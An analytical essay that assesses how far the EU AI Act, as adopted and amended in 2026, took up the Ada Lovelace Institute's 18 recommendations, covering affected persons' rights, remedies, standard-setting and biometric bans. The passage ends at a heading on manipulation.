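# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 18 recommendations for the EU AI Act

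## The briefing and the draft law it set out to change

*People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*, a policy briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes 18 changes to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The law was still a draft when the institute published the briefing on 31 March 2022. The institute wrote mainly for the EU policymakers who would amend that draft. It also had governments elsewhere in mind, because no other jurisdiction had yet attempted a comprehensive AI law and the first one seemed likely to become a model.

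The institute is an independent research organisation with bases in the UK and Brussels. It had worked mostly in the UK since its start in 2019, and it widened its focus to EU law because of the draft. *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a post by the institute, explained this change and already contained the briefing's main themes. For the legal analysis, the institute turned to Lilian Edwards, a professor of law at Newcastle University, and published her expert opinion on the same day as the briefing. Edwards was on part-time secondment to the institute at the time, so the two documents amount to one position rather than two independent judgements of the draft.

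### The 2021 proposal

The draft law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, each with its own rule.

| Level | Rule in the 2021 proposal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban (Article 5) | Social scoring by public authorities; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
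| High risk | Access to the market only for systems that meet set requirements (Article 6 onwards) | Exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring |
| Limited risk | Duty to disclose (Article 52) | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition |
| Minimal risk | No new duties, only voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69) | Spam filters, video games |

Euronews (2021) reported that the Commission expected most AI applications to fall into the lowest risk level. Most of the legal requirements applied to the high-risk level. In *The EU AI Act*, a separate explainer of the draft, Edwards (2022) pointed out that duties did not increase gradually with risk. High-risk systems carried extensive duties, a handful of other systems carried a duty to disclose, and she expected the bans to apply very rarely in practice.

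A system could count as high-risk in two ways. It could be a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose could be one of the uses listed in Annex III under eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. "Intended purpose" meant the use that the provider gave in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

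The draft placed most duties on the provider, meaning whoever developed a system, or had it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The other main actor was the "user" (the "deployer" in the Act as adopted), the organisation that ran the system under its own authority, such as a local council with a fraud-detection tool or an employer with hiring software. Importers and distributors also had duties, so the briefing's claim that the provider and user were the only actors in the draft is slightly too strong. The draft had no term for the people a system affected, such as a job applicant whose CV the software rejected.

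This arrangement came from EU product-safety law, in particular the New Legislative Framework of 2008, which governs goods such as toys and machinery. Under that model, a manufacturer designs a product to meet legal requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, and certifies that it meets them before selling it. National market surveillance authorities check products once they are on sale. Similarly, an AI provider would build a high-risk system to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, then put it through a conformity assessment (the check against those requirements) before bringing it to market. For most high-risk systems, the provider could do the check itself. Fines for breaking the law could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

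The EU's legal powers partly determined the choice of model. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the European Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that its internal market works. Some member states were already considering AI rules, and the Commission feared a patchwork. A law based on Article 114 deals most easily with products that cross borders and the firms that sell them. The Commission also promised there to protect fundamental rights, and the institute's disagreement with the draft was largely about whether a product law could do that.

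### Edwards's diagnosis

Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, welcomed the 2021 proposal in principle but found four faults in it: it largely ignored the many parties that AI systems pass through, gave no rights to the people those systems affect, listed risky systems arbitrarily, and required no general assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights.

Edwards's argument about many hands contrasts AI with household goods. The maker of a dishwasher knows best how to make it safe, so it is reasonable to place most of the duties on the maker, before the sale. "But AI is not a dishwasher," she wrote. An AI system's behaviour can change with new data and new uses, and several firms may have supplied parts of it. The same facial recognition software can control entry to a prison or track shoppers for advertising, and nobody can judge its risk without knowing how it will be used. A provider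 can design a system for human oversight, but only the organisation that runs the system can make that oversight work. Under the draft, a user who made a "substantial modification" to a system became a provider, with a provider's duties. Edwards thought this would miss the many organisations that buy a system off the shelf and do not think of themselves as modifying anything.

She compared the draft's treatment of rights with that of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, where complaints from individuals and activists have driven much of the enforcement. The 2021 proposal gave people affected by an AI system no say in the provider's certification of it or in the technical standards behind the certificate, and no way to complain afterwards. Her remedies included an EU ombudsman for AI. The draft left people's GDPR rights in force, but those rights depend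 on the processing of personal data, and a system can affect people without processing their data.

Edwards called the risk lists political compromises of a particular moment. She cited a Council draft of November 2021, which added insurance and digital critical infrastructure to the high-risk systems with little or no explanation but left out emotion recognition, a technology that many regard as unscientific. The Commission replied that a fixed list gives providers certainty, because they only have to look up whether their system is on it, and spares them from rating their own risk. Edwards accepted that firms might game a criteria-based test if they applied it themselves, and she suggested a third-party check, which would take some money and time. The Commission's reply does not answer her main objection, which is that without stated criteria, nobody can argue in court that a system is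 on the wrong list, and it is hard to say what should be added later.

Edwards's most ambitious point was that the 2021 proposal contained no duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before release, although by her count it mentions those rights 80 times. The requirements for high-risk systems came closest to such a duty, but they did not cover search engines, content moderation or most profiling, and only three of the relevant articles referred to fundamental rights. She called this a step back from the GDPR, saying that it already requires an impact assessment for all machine-learning systems that process personal data. That overstates the contrast, because elsewhere in the opinion she describes the GDPR duty as one for certain types of high-risk processing. She acknowledged that the draft's definition of AI included ordinary rule-based software and that assessing every such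 system would be expensive, especially for deployers. Narrowing the law's scope was one way to reduce the burden, but some civil society groups opposed it.

She did not expect lawmakers to accept all of her proposals. "Major structural change is politically unlikely," she wrote, given the work that the Commission and Council had already put into the text, and she gave the fundamental rights assessment as an example of a change that might be unrealistic. The briefing is consistent with that forecast, since it takes up her first three points but barely addresses the fourth. None of the 18 recommendations calls for a general assessment before deployment. The closest, recommendation 13, concerns evaluations of high-risk systems already in use.

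### The 18 recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute worked through the draft title by title and ended each recommendation with an action, in most cases an amendment to a particular article. In short form, with title numbers from the 2021 proposal, it asked the legislators to:

1. Add "affected persons" to the law's definitions.
2. Rename "users" as "deployers".
3. Set a system's risk category by its reasonably foreseeable purpose instead of its intended purpose.
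4. Treat use beyond the reasonably foreseeable purpose as a "substantial modification".
5. Set clear criteria for each risk category, which courts can review and which include systemic and environmental risks.
6. Extend the ban on live biometric identification to later identification from recordings, to private and online spaces, and to private actors.
7. Add biometric categorisation and emotion recognition to the prohibited practices.
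8. Allow exceptional use of an "unacceptable risk" system only if it passes a "reinforced proportionality test".
9. Publish every decision that approves such an exception.
10. Strengthen the bans on manipulation by dropping the word "subliminal", widening "vulnerability" and adding economic damage.
11. Let the Commission add whole new categories to Annex III.
12. Add systemic and environmental risk to the criteria for extending Annex III.
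13. Require regular "impact evaluations" of all high-risk systems.
14. Make all high-risk systems transparent to affected persons.
15. Delete Title IV, on limited-risk systems, and move those systems to higher categories.
16. Give affected persons a right to complain, a right to collective action and a right to information.
17. Give civil society a formal place in standard-setting, and oblige the Commission to review standards before use.
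18. Give market surveillance authorities the resources that their role requires.

Recommendation 15 contains a slip. It refers to criteria "defined in recommendation 4", but the criteria are in recommendation 5.

The institute said its 18 recommendations focus on three areas: the power of affected people to take part in regulation, from standard-setting to enforcement; a definition of "risk" that extends beyond individual rights, health and safety to systemic and environmental harm; and a governance framework that fits how different actors develop and adapt AI. It called recommendations 1 and 16 the priority for legislators. The two depend on each other, since defining affected persons has little effect unless the law also gives them rights, and the law must define who holds those rights.

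### From draft to law

In April 2022 Edwards thought the law would probably pass in the first half of 2023, but it took about a year longer. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each settled a position on the 2021 proposal, the Parliament in June 2023. They then negotiated a joint text with the Commission in meetings known as trilogues and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It keeps the four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and all the other rules were to follow by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026, an amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed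 the main rules for high-risk systems, on the ground that technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were running late. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

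The institute's demands changed over time. For the trilogues it issued *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), which covered only some of the 18 recommendations. It kept the two new definitions, the remedies for affected persons, the reviewable criteria, the power to add categories to Annex III and the wider participation in standard-setting. It dropped the broader biometric bans and the change from intended to foreseeable purpose. Much of the paper dealt with a central EU regulator and with foundation models, the large models on which other firms build their own applications. Two of its positions are surprising given the 2022 papers. The institute now defended the Commission's original method of classifying high-risk systems, because the Council and Parliament both wanted an extra "filter" that could let developers argue that their systems did not belong on the list. It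 also asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment before deployment, a change that Edwards had thought perhaps unrealistic but that was in the Parliament's text eighteen months later.

On 30 January 2024, when the agreed text was awaiting formal approval, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) urged governments and the Parliament to pass it. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, called it a "workable, pragmatic compromise", though "not perfect", and argued that a delay into 2025 would force the EU to start again. He did not go through the 18 recommendations, so his endorsement is weak evidence of whether they were adopted.

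### What the verdicts mean

Each recommendation receives one of three verdicts, based on the Act as amended in 2026. "Adopted" means the law contains what the institute asked for, in the institute's words or to the same effect. "Partly adopted" means the law contains some of it, or a weaker form. "Not adopted" means the law lacks it.

The verdicts apply to the wording of the law, not its enforcement, which for most duties on high-risk systems cannot begin before December 2027. A match between a recommendation and the law does not show that the briefing caused the change, because others made proposals too. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself noted that 115 civil society organisations had put forward their own recommendations in late 2021, and Edwards acknowledged that others had also proposed the word "deployer".

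## Rights for people affected by AI

Of the institute's two priorities, recommendation 1 would name the people affected by AI in the law, and recommendation 16 would give them remedies.

### Affected persons and deployers

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted "affected person" to mean any person or organisation that the deployment of an AI system ultimately affects, "directly or indirectly". An affected person may be neither a "data subject", the GDPR's term for someone whose personal data an organisation processes, nor a "user", which in the 2021 proposal meant the organisation running the system. The institute's own examples are a student whose final grade comes from an AI system and a job applicant whose CV goes through one, but both are also data subjects. A clearer case is someone living in a district that the police patrol more heavily because software predicts more crime there. If the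 software uses only the locations of past offences, the resident may have no claim under the GDPR, even though the software's output affects how often the police stop her.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 2 includes "affected persons that are located in the Union" in the law's scope, but the definitions in Article 3 have no entry for them. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 defined them as any natural person or group of persons subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it, but the negotiators dropped that definition.

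The institute's definition would protect a small firm that a bank's software refuses a loan, while the Parliament's would protect groups but not companies. In the Act, the term matters mainly for Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation to an affected person "subject to a decision". That excludes the resident of the heavily patrolled district. The legislators' caution has some merit, since "indirectly" has no obvious limit and could extend to a rejected applicant's whole family, but this justifies narrowing the definition rather than omitting it. The Act partly adopts Recommendation 1.

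Recommendation 2 would rename the "user" as the "deployer". In ordinary speech, the user of a hiring website is the applicant who uploads a CV, but in the 2021 proposal it was the employer. Edwards (2022) called the term confusing in *Regulating AI in Europe*, the expert opinion behind the briefing, and she herself uses "users" sometimes for the organisations running a system and sometimes for the people it affects. The legislators adopted the recommendation, and Article 3(4) of the Act defines the new term almost exactly as the institute suggested.

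### The remedies the institute wanted

Under recommendation 16, affected people could complain to the national market surveillance authority, go to domestic courts "where relevant", bring collective actions, and obtain information beyond what the GDPR already gives them. The institute left much open, including what the information should contain and who could lead a collective action. Recommendation 14 would add a duty to notify by extending the disclosure duty for limited-risk systems to every high-risk system, though the institute had not yet worked out how to do this in practice.

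Edwards wanted the right to complain to cover all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. She also doubted that national authorities could cope with the complaints. She argued that national regulators had sometimes become bottlenecks under the GDPR or were at risk of capture by industry. She therefore proposed an independent EU AI ombudsman, an idea from consumer and administrative law. The ombudsman would collect complaints from across the EU, group those about the same problem, and pass them to the responsible regulator or court as "super-complaints" for priority action. It would also publish reports and help civil society organisations prepare collective cases.

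Grouping complaints is useful because discrimination is often visible only across many cases. An applicant rejected by software cannot tell whether it generally ranks older people lower, and her complaint alone gives an authority little to investigate. Two hundred complaints about the same product, from several countries, would give it much more. Grouping works only if people know that AI played a part in the decision, so the ombudsman would depend on the duty to notify.

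The briefing did not include the ombudsman, and the Act does not create one. The closest thing is a new power that the European Union's 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act. The AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises, mainly those that a developer of a general-purpose model builds on its own model and those within very large online platforms. But it is a regulator, and the amendment does not require it to group complaints or help the people who make them.

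### The job applicant under three texts

Both the 2021 proposal and the Act list CV-sorting software as high-risk, so the institute's example of the job applicant allows a direct comparison of the two.

| What the applicant wants | 2021 proposal | With the briefing's amendments | The Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that AI was used | No general right | Yes | Yes (Article 26(11)) |
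| To learn the reasons | GDPR only | A right to information, content open | Explanation from the employer (Article 86) or under the GDPR |
| To complain to the AI authority | No right | Yes | Yes (Article 85) |
| To go to court | Existing law only | Yes, "where relevant" | Existing law only |
| To benefit from a collective action | No | Yes | For consumers (Article 110), so probably not for her |

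Under the 2021 proposal, the applicant would probably not have learned that software had ranked her. A public database would have listed the product, but not the employers using it. The Act still does not require private companies to register their use of high-risk systems, as AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) notes.

The Act partly adopts Recommendation 14. It requires the employer to tell the applicant about the system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the Commission's site about the law, deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system. A single sentence in the job advertisement might be enough, because the article requires no detail and sets no time for the notice. The article does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical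 devices, and police systems are subject to the rules of a separate data-protection directive.

If the employer turns her down, the applicant can ask for an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
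- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The employer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Recital 171, in the Act's preamble, narrows the right to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Suppose the software ranks 500 CVs and a recruiter reads only the top 20. An applicant ranked 300th has a good case, because no person considered her. If the recruiter read every CV and glanced at the scores, the employer could argue that the decision was mainly human, and the applicant would have trouble proving otherwise.

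The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation when software decides alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman whom an algorithm rated too unreliable for a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of this right. That is probably too pessimistic for hiring, where a person usually signs off. The GDPR right covers only decisions taken "solely" by automated means, so Article 86 adds most where a recruiter relies heavily on software but does not leave the decision entirely to it.

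### Making an explanation usable

An explanation helps the applicant only if she can act on it. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, asks for EU guidelines that connect Article 86 to the right to complain. A consumer would request an explanation and, if it suggested a breach of the Act, take it to the market surveillance authority. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Article 86 sets no deadline, but BEUC wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give reasons for its refusal within a short, fixed period.

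BEUC interprets the words "clear and meaningful" broadly. It argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also applies to the Act, and that an explanation must therefore let people spot failures such as missing human oversight or biased data. The article's purpose supports this reading, since recital 171 says the explanation should help people exercise their rights. The article's wording supports it less, because an employer could meet it by describing the software's role and the main reasons for a rejection, without revealing anything about how the provider tested the product. BEUC seems aware of this weakness, because it suggests changing the law if guidelines prove insufficient.

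The 2026 amendment, adopted six months later, did not change Article 86. It required the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26 but not on Article 86. An employer that fails to notify applicants breaches Article 26 and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not list Article 86 among the provisions that carry this fine, so for most deployers the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

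### When the rights take effect

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that as the starting date for Article 86 in a consumer manual. The 2026 amendment kept this date but postponed the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk, and the duty to notify, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so it most likely has no practical effect before then. An applicant could argue that a system is high-risk simply because Annex III lists it, but an employer would reply that the rule giving the list its legal force does not yet apply.

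The main reasons for the delay, late standards and late national authorities, apply poorly to the applicant's rights. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses software or to explain a rejection. But it does need to know whether the software is high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on this were still a draft in May 2026, so there is some reason to delay these rights too.

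Some applicants will wait longer for a notice or an explanation because, under recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, the exemption for existing systems covers every later copy of the same type and model until the design changes significantly. If a vendor sells one copy of a CV-sorting product in November 2027, an employer who buys the unchanged product in 2029 appears to owe applicants neither under the Act. Hiring software changes often, which may end many of these exemptions, but applicants cannot easily establish when a change was significant.

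### How strong the complaint right is

The right to complain is the broadest of the new remedies. According to Springlex's online copy of the article, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain. The complaint need not concern a high-risk system, which is close to what Edwards wanted, and the complainant need not be affected. The right has applied since August 2026, but for now people can use it only against breaches of rules already in force, such as the bans.

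In April 2024 a coalition of digital rights and human rights groups judged in AlgorithmWatch's analysis that the complaint right "lacks teeth", because nobody could yet know how well the authorities would enforce the law. The wording of Article 85 is a better reason, since it requires authorities only to take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to inform complainants of the progress and outcome of their complaints, and complainants can go to court if an authority ignores them for three months. The Parliament's 2023 text had similar guarantees, but negotiators removed them. EU product law already required market surveillance authorities to have procedures for following up complaints, and the 2021 proposal applied that law to AI. Article 85 therefore turned an existing channel into an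 explicit right but added little to what happens after a complaint arrives.

The coalition also said that public interest organisations could not complain to the national authorities. This does not match the text. Legal persons have the right to complain, as the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* notes, and a registered association is a legal person. The Act is more generous here than the GDPR, which lets each member state decide whether an organisation may complain without a mandate from someone affected. The coalition was right, however, that the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR rule that lets a person appoint an organisation to complain on their behalf. Edwards had also asked for such a rule.

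Collective action comes through a separate law, the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations seek court orders or compensation when a trader's breach harms the collective interests of consumers. Springlex's *Article 110 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2024) contains the provision that adds the Act to this directive, as BEUC had called for in 2022. The addition applies from 27 July 2026 and suits a group of borrowers whom a bank's software has treated unfairly. It is a poor fit for the institute's own examples, because a job applicant is probably not acting as a consumer and a public exam board is not usually a trader.

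The AI Act partly adopts Recommendation 16. It gives affected people an individual complaint, a right to information and a limited form of collective action, but no new right to sue. Recital 170 says that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies", which for the applicant means mainly discrimination law and the GDPR.

### Who writes the standards

Recommendation 17 concerned an earlier stage, when standards bodies turn the Act's general requirements into technical instructions. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard therefore largely determines, for example, how much testing for bias is enough. Edwards objected that "unelected industry-dominated technical bodies" would do this work without hearing the people affected.

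CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are writing the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send delegations and hold the votes, and many of the experts work for companies. European organisations for consumers and trade unions can take part and comment but cannot vote. Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, tells participants to seek a balanced representation of interests, and Article 67 sets up an advisory forum that includes civil society, which the Commission consults when it requests standards. Neither article gives civil society a vote on a standard's content, so they fall short of the formal role the institute wanted. Few civil society organisations can afford to send an expert to years of committee meetings, so Edwards called for funding and technical help for them, and for experiments with citizens' juries.

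The institute also wanted the Commission to review standards before anyone could rely on them. General EU law on standardisation already required much of this in 2022. The Commission has to check a harmonised standard against its original request, and the legal presumption begins only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Recommendation 17 is partly adopted.

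The Commission had asked for the first AI standards by 30 April 2025, but the work was still behind schedule more than a year later, when the legislators adopted the 2026 amendment. This delay occurred without wider participation, which might have slowed the work further.

### Resources for the authorities

Recommendation 18, which asked that market surveillance authorities have the means to handle the work created by a right to complain, was partly adopted. Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The 2021 proposal already contained a similar duty, with a yearly report to the Commission on whether resources were adequate, but the Act requires that report only every two years. The institute also wanted the law to clarify how authorities should deal with individual complaints, but Article 85 leaves that to the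 authorities.

The institute also hoped that market surveillance authorities would cooperate with other regulators, and the 2026 amendment partly provides for this. It obliges them to work closely with the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights and to obtain documents about an AI system from its provider or deployer when such a body needs them. A job applicant who suspects discrimination could therefore complain to an equality body, which could request the records on the hiring software. But the request has to go through the market surveillance authority, so a weak authority would delay this process as well.

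Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. About a year later, only a limited number had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, where the national decision was not yet final. Several other countries had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

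## Prohibited uses and the exceptions to them

A ban should keep an AI system out of use, while complaints and explanations help people after a system has affected them. Article 5 of the 2021 proposal banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. In recommendations 6 to 10, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for more bans, stricter conditions for exceptions, and broader wording on manipulation.

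### Identification, categorisation and emotion recognition

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or walk. Biometric identification compares these data with a database to find out who the person is. A post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* distinguishes this from verification, which checks that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification is "real-time" if the software matches faces without significant delay, and it still counts as real-time if a police force adds a short artificial delay. Retrospective or "post" identification uses recorded material, such as last week's footage of a demonstration.

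Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups, for example by ethnicity or sexual orientation, without necessarily identifying them. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from biometric data.

### The case for wider bans

Recommendation 6 would extend the ban on live identification to cover retrospective identification, private and online spaces, and private actors. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that surveillance discourages people from speaking and assembling freely whether the matching happens live or later. Someone worried about police identifying her at a demonstration may stay away even if they would only do so the following week. The institute gave the example of Clearview AI, which lets police match a photo of an unknown person to images scraped from the internet. It is one of the most controversial facial recognition services, but the draft's ban would not cover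 it because it would count as retrospective.

Live matching carries a particular danger because officers can stop the wrong person before there is time to check the result. But retrospective matching can search years of stored footage. The institute acknowledged that there was much less research on private uses, and it expected comparable risks with less justification and fewer remedies.

Recommendation 7 would ban biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The institute objected that the categories may be unstable or depend on social convention, citing systems built to predict sexuality or criminality from photographs of faces. It saw no scientific basis for inferring emotions from facial expressions and compared the practice to phrenology, the discredited reading of character from the skull. Recital 44 of the Act is worded more cautiously, referring to limited reliability and to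 how expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person.

Better technology would weaken part of the case against emotion recognition but not the case against identification, because more accurate identification makes surveillance more effective. The institute therefore said that legislators could move categorisation and emotion recognition to a list of technologies permitted in exceptional circumstances if evidence of benefit appeared. It noted early research on detecting Parkinson's disease from facial expressions in videos. Until such evidence appeared, those who wanted to use the technology would bear the burden of proof.

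### The reinforced proportionality test

The draft already let police use live identification for some purposes, such as finding missing children, if a judge or an independent authority approved. Recommendation 8 would build on that procedure with a "reinforced proportionality test". Suppose the police want to scan faces at a railway station to find an abducted child. They would have to show that:

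1. A law permits this use.
2. Scanning the station serves the objective, for instance because the abductor is likely to travel through it.
3. The scan is necessary, because less intrusive methods such as giving staff a photograph would not be enough.
4. The scan goes no further than needed in extent and time, so that it covers one station for two days rather than every station for a year.
5. The benefits outweigh the harm to individuals, to groups such as minorities, to society and to the environment.

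Steps 1 to 4 come from the ordinary test that the EU's Court of Justice applies to limits on fundamental rights. Step 5 would strengthen that test by requiring a public body to authorise the use and the system to meet all the rules for high-risk systems.

Step 5 is hard to apply case by case. Two days of scanning at one station do little damage to society, and a judge who weighs that against a child's life will nearly always approve the scanning. The societal harm comes from the combined effect of hundreds of approvals, and from the cameras and software that stay in place between them. The institute did not explain how a judge should take this cumulative harm into account.

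The EU's data protection authorities and many civil society groups wanted no exceptions for automated recognition of people in public places. They object to any test on the grounds that an official procedure for approving a practice also makes it legitimate. The institute called the arguments for complete bans "persuasive" and offered the test as a fallback "should a ban not be adopted". This is a fair reply on live identification, because the draft already contained exceptions and a stricter test could only narrow them. It is less convincing for the other bans, because the institute wanted the test for every system under Article 5 "where a case might be made" for its use, which could create exceptions where the draft had none. The institute did say that some practices should stay completely banned, but it gave only an example, not a list.

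Recommendation 9 would require every decision approving such an exception to be published, except for legitimately confidential information. The institute reasoned that people would trust the law only if they could examine the justification for each use of a technology classified as unacceptable under the law itself. Publishing a decision during a search could warn a suspect, but authorities could wait until the search was over.

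### What the Act bans

After the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* noted that the final list of bans is "considerably longer" than the Commission's original. The table compares the main biometric uses.

| Use | 2021 proposal | With the briefing's amendments | The Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police identify people live in a public square | Ban with exceptions | Complete ban, or exceptions under the reinforced test | Ban with exceptions |
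| Police search recorded footage | High-risk | Same as above | High-risk, with authorisation for some searches |
| A shop identifies its visitors | High-risk | Same as above | High-risk |
| A company scrapes faces to build a recognition database | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban |
| An employer infers workers' emotions | Duty to disclose; high-risk for some purposes | Ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
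| A shop infers customers' emotions | Duty to disclose | Ban | High-risk, with a duty to disclose |
| Software infers sexual orientation from faces | Duty to disclose | Ban | Ban |

The ban on scraping comes closest to the institute's concern about Clearview AI. It covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a tool that looks for one named criminal is legal, but a company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everyone. The ban does not cover databases that companies built before it took effect and no longer expand in this way. Data-protection law still applies to those databases, and the Commission considers that such untargeted scraping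 was already unlawful under that law.

Retrospective identification by police remains legal. Article 26(10), in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires police to request authorisation within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exception is wide, because naming an unknown face on a recording is an obvious use of the technology. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. But the law sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, so one broken window at a demonstration might give police a reason to search the footage. These rules apply only from 2 December 2027.

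In April 2024, a coalition of rights groups argued in an analysis published by AlgorithmWatch that the Act largely ignores the harms of retrospective recognition. The coalition said that police could easily circumvent the safeguards and that the Act might accept a lower threshold than existing data-protection law. The wide exception supports the criticism about circumvention, but the one about the threshold is weaker because Article 26(10) leaves the stricter data-protection rules in force.

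The Act partly adopts Recommendation 6. The scraping ban covers private companies and online material, and the Act forbids some retrospective searches, but the Act does not ban private companies from using identification systems. A shop that wants to recognise its visitors is subject to the high-risk rules and the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data.

### Emotions and sensitive traits

Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this broadly in some respects. The ban extends to job applicants, and an employer may not use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression. The guidelines also draw some fine distinctions:

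- A call centre may not track its employees' anger, but may track its customers' anger.
- A broadcaster may count how often presenters smile, but a system that concludes they are happy is emotion recognition.
- Software may detect a driver's fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion.

The Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data, including typing patterns, so software used to detect anger in the wording of employees' emails falls outside it. The article itself contains no such limit, and the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

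The scientific objection to emotion recognition applies equally when it is used on customers, suspects and asylum seekers. The Act singles out work and education because of the imbalance of power there, but an asylum seeker has even less power over a border official than an employee has over an employer. The European Parliament's 2023 text extended the ban to police and border authorities, but the final Act did not. The coalition said the result showed a willingness to test the most intrusive systems on the most marginalised people.

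The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, religion, philosophical convictions, politics or membership of a trade union. It applies everywhere, not just in workplaces and schools as the coalition wrongly states. It does not cover traits such as age and disability, the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, or some categorisation in law enforcement. The Act therefore adopts Recommendation 7 only in part.

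### How police obtain an exception

The Act allows police to use live identification in public places for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to Article 5, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a court or independent authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, with strict limits on time, place and the people concerned. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system.

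Much of this was already in the 2021 proposal. The 24-hour deadline, the rights assessment and the registration are new, and they bring the procedure closer to the institute's test. But the authority does not have to weigh harm to society or the environment, so the Act partly adopts recommendation 8.

The coalition complained that the Act opens the way to legalising live facial recognition in the EU for the first time. Whether this happens depends on the member states, because police can use an exception only where national law provides for it, and a country may keep a complete ban. The coalition's warning about national security is more serious, because the Act does not apply to systems used solely for that purpose. A government that invoked national security would need neither an exception nor an authorisation under Article 5.

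The Act also adopts part of Recommendation 9, in a weak form. Police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each live use. Those authorities report the number and outcome of requests to the Commission, which publishes a yearly summary of aggregated data. The summary could show how many requests courts approved and refused, but not why they approved any of them. The register does not fill this gap, because police entries go into a section closed to the public.

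### Manipulation and vulnerability

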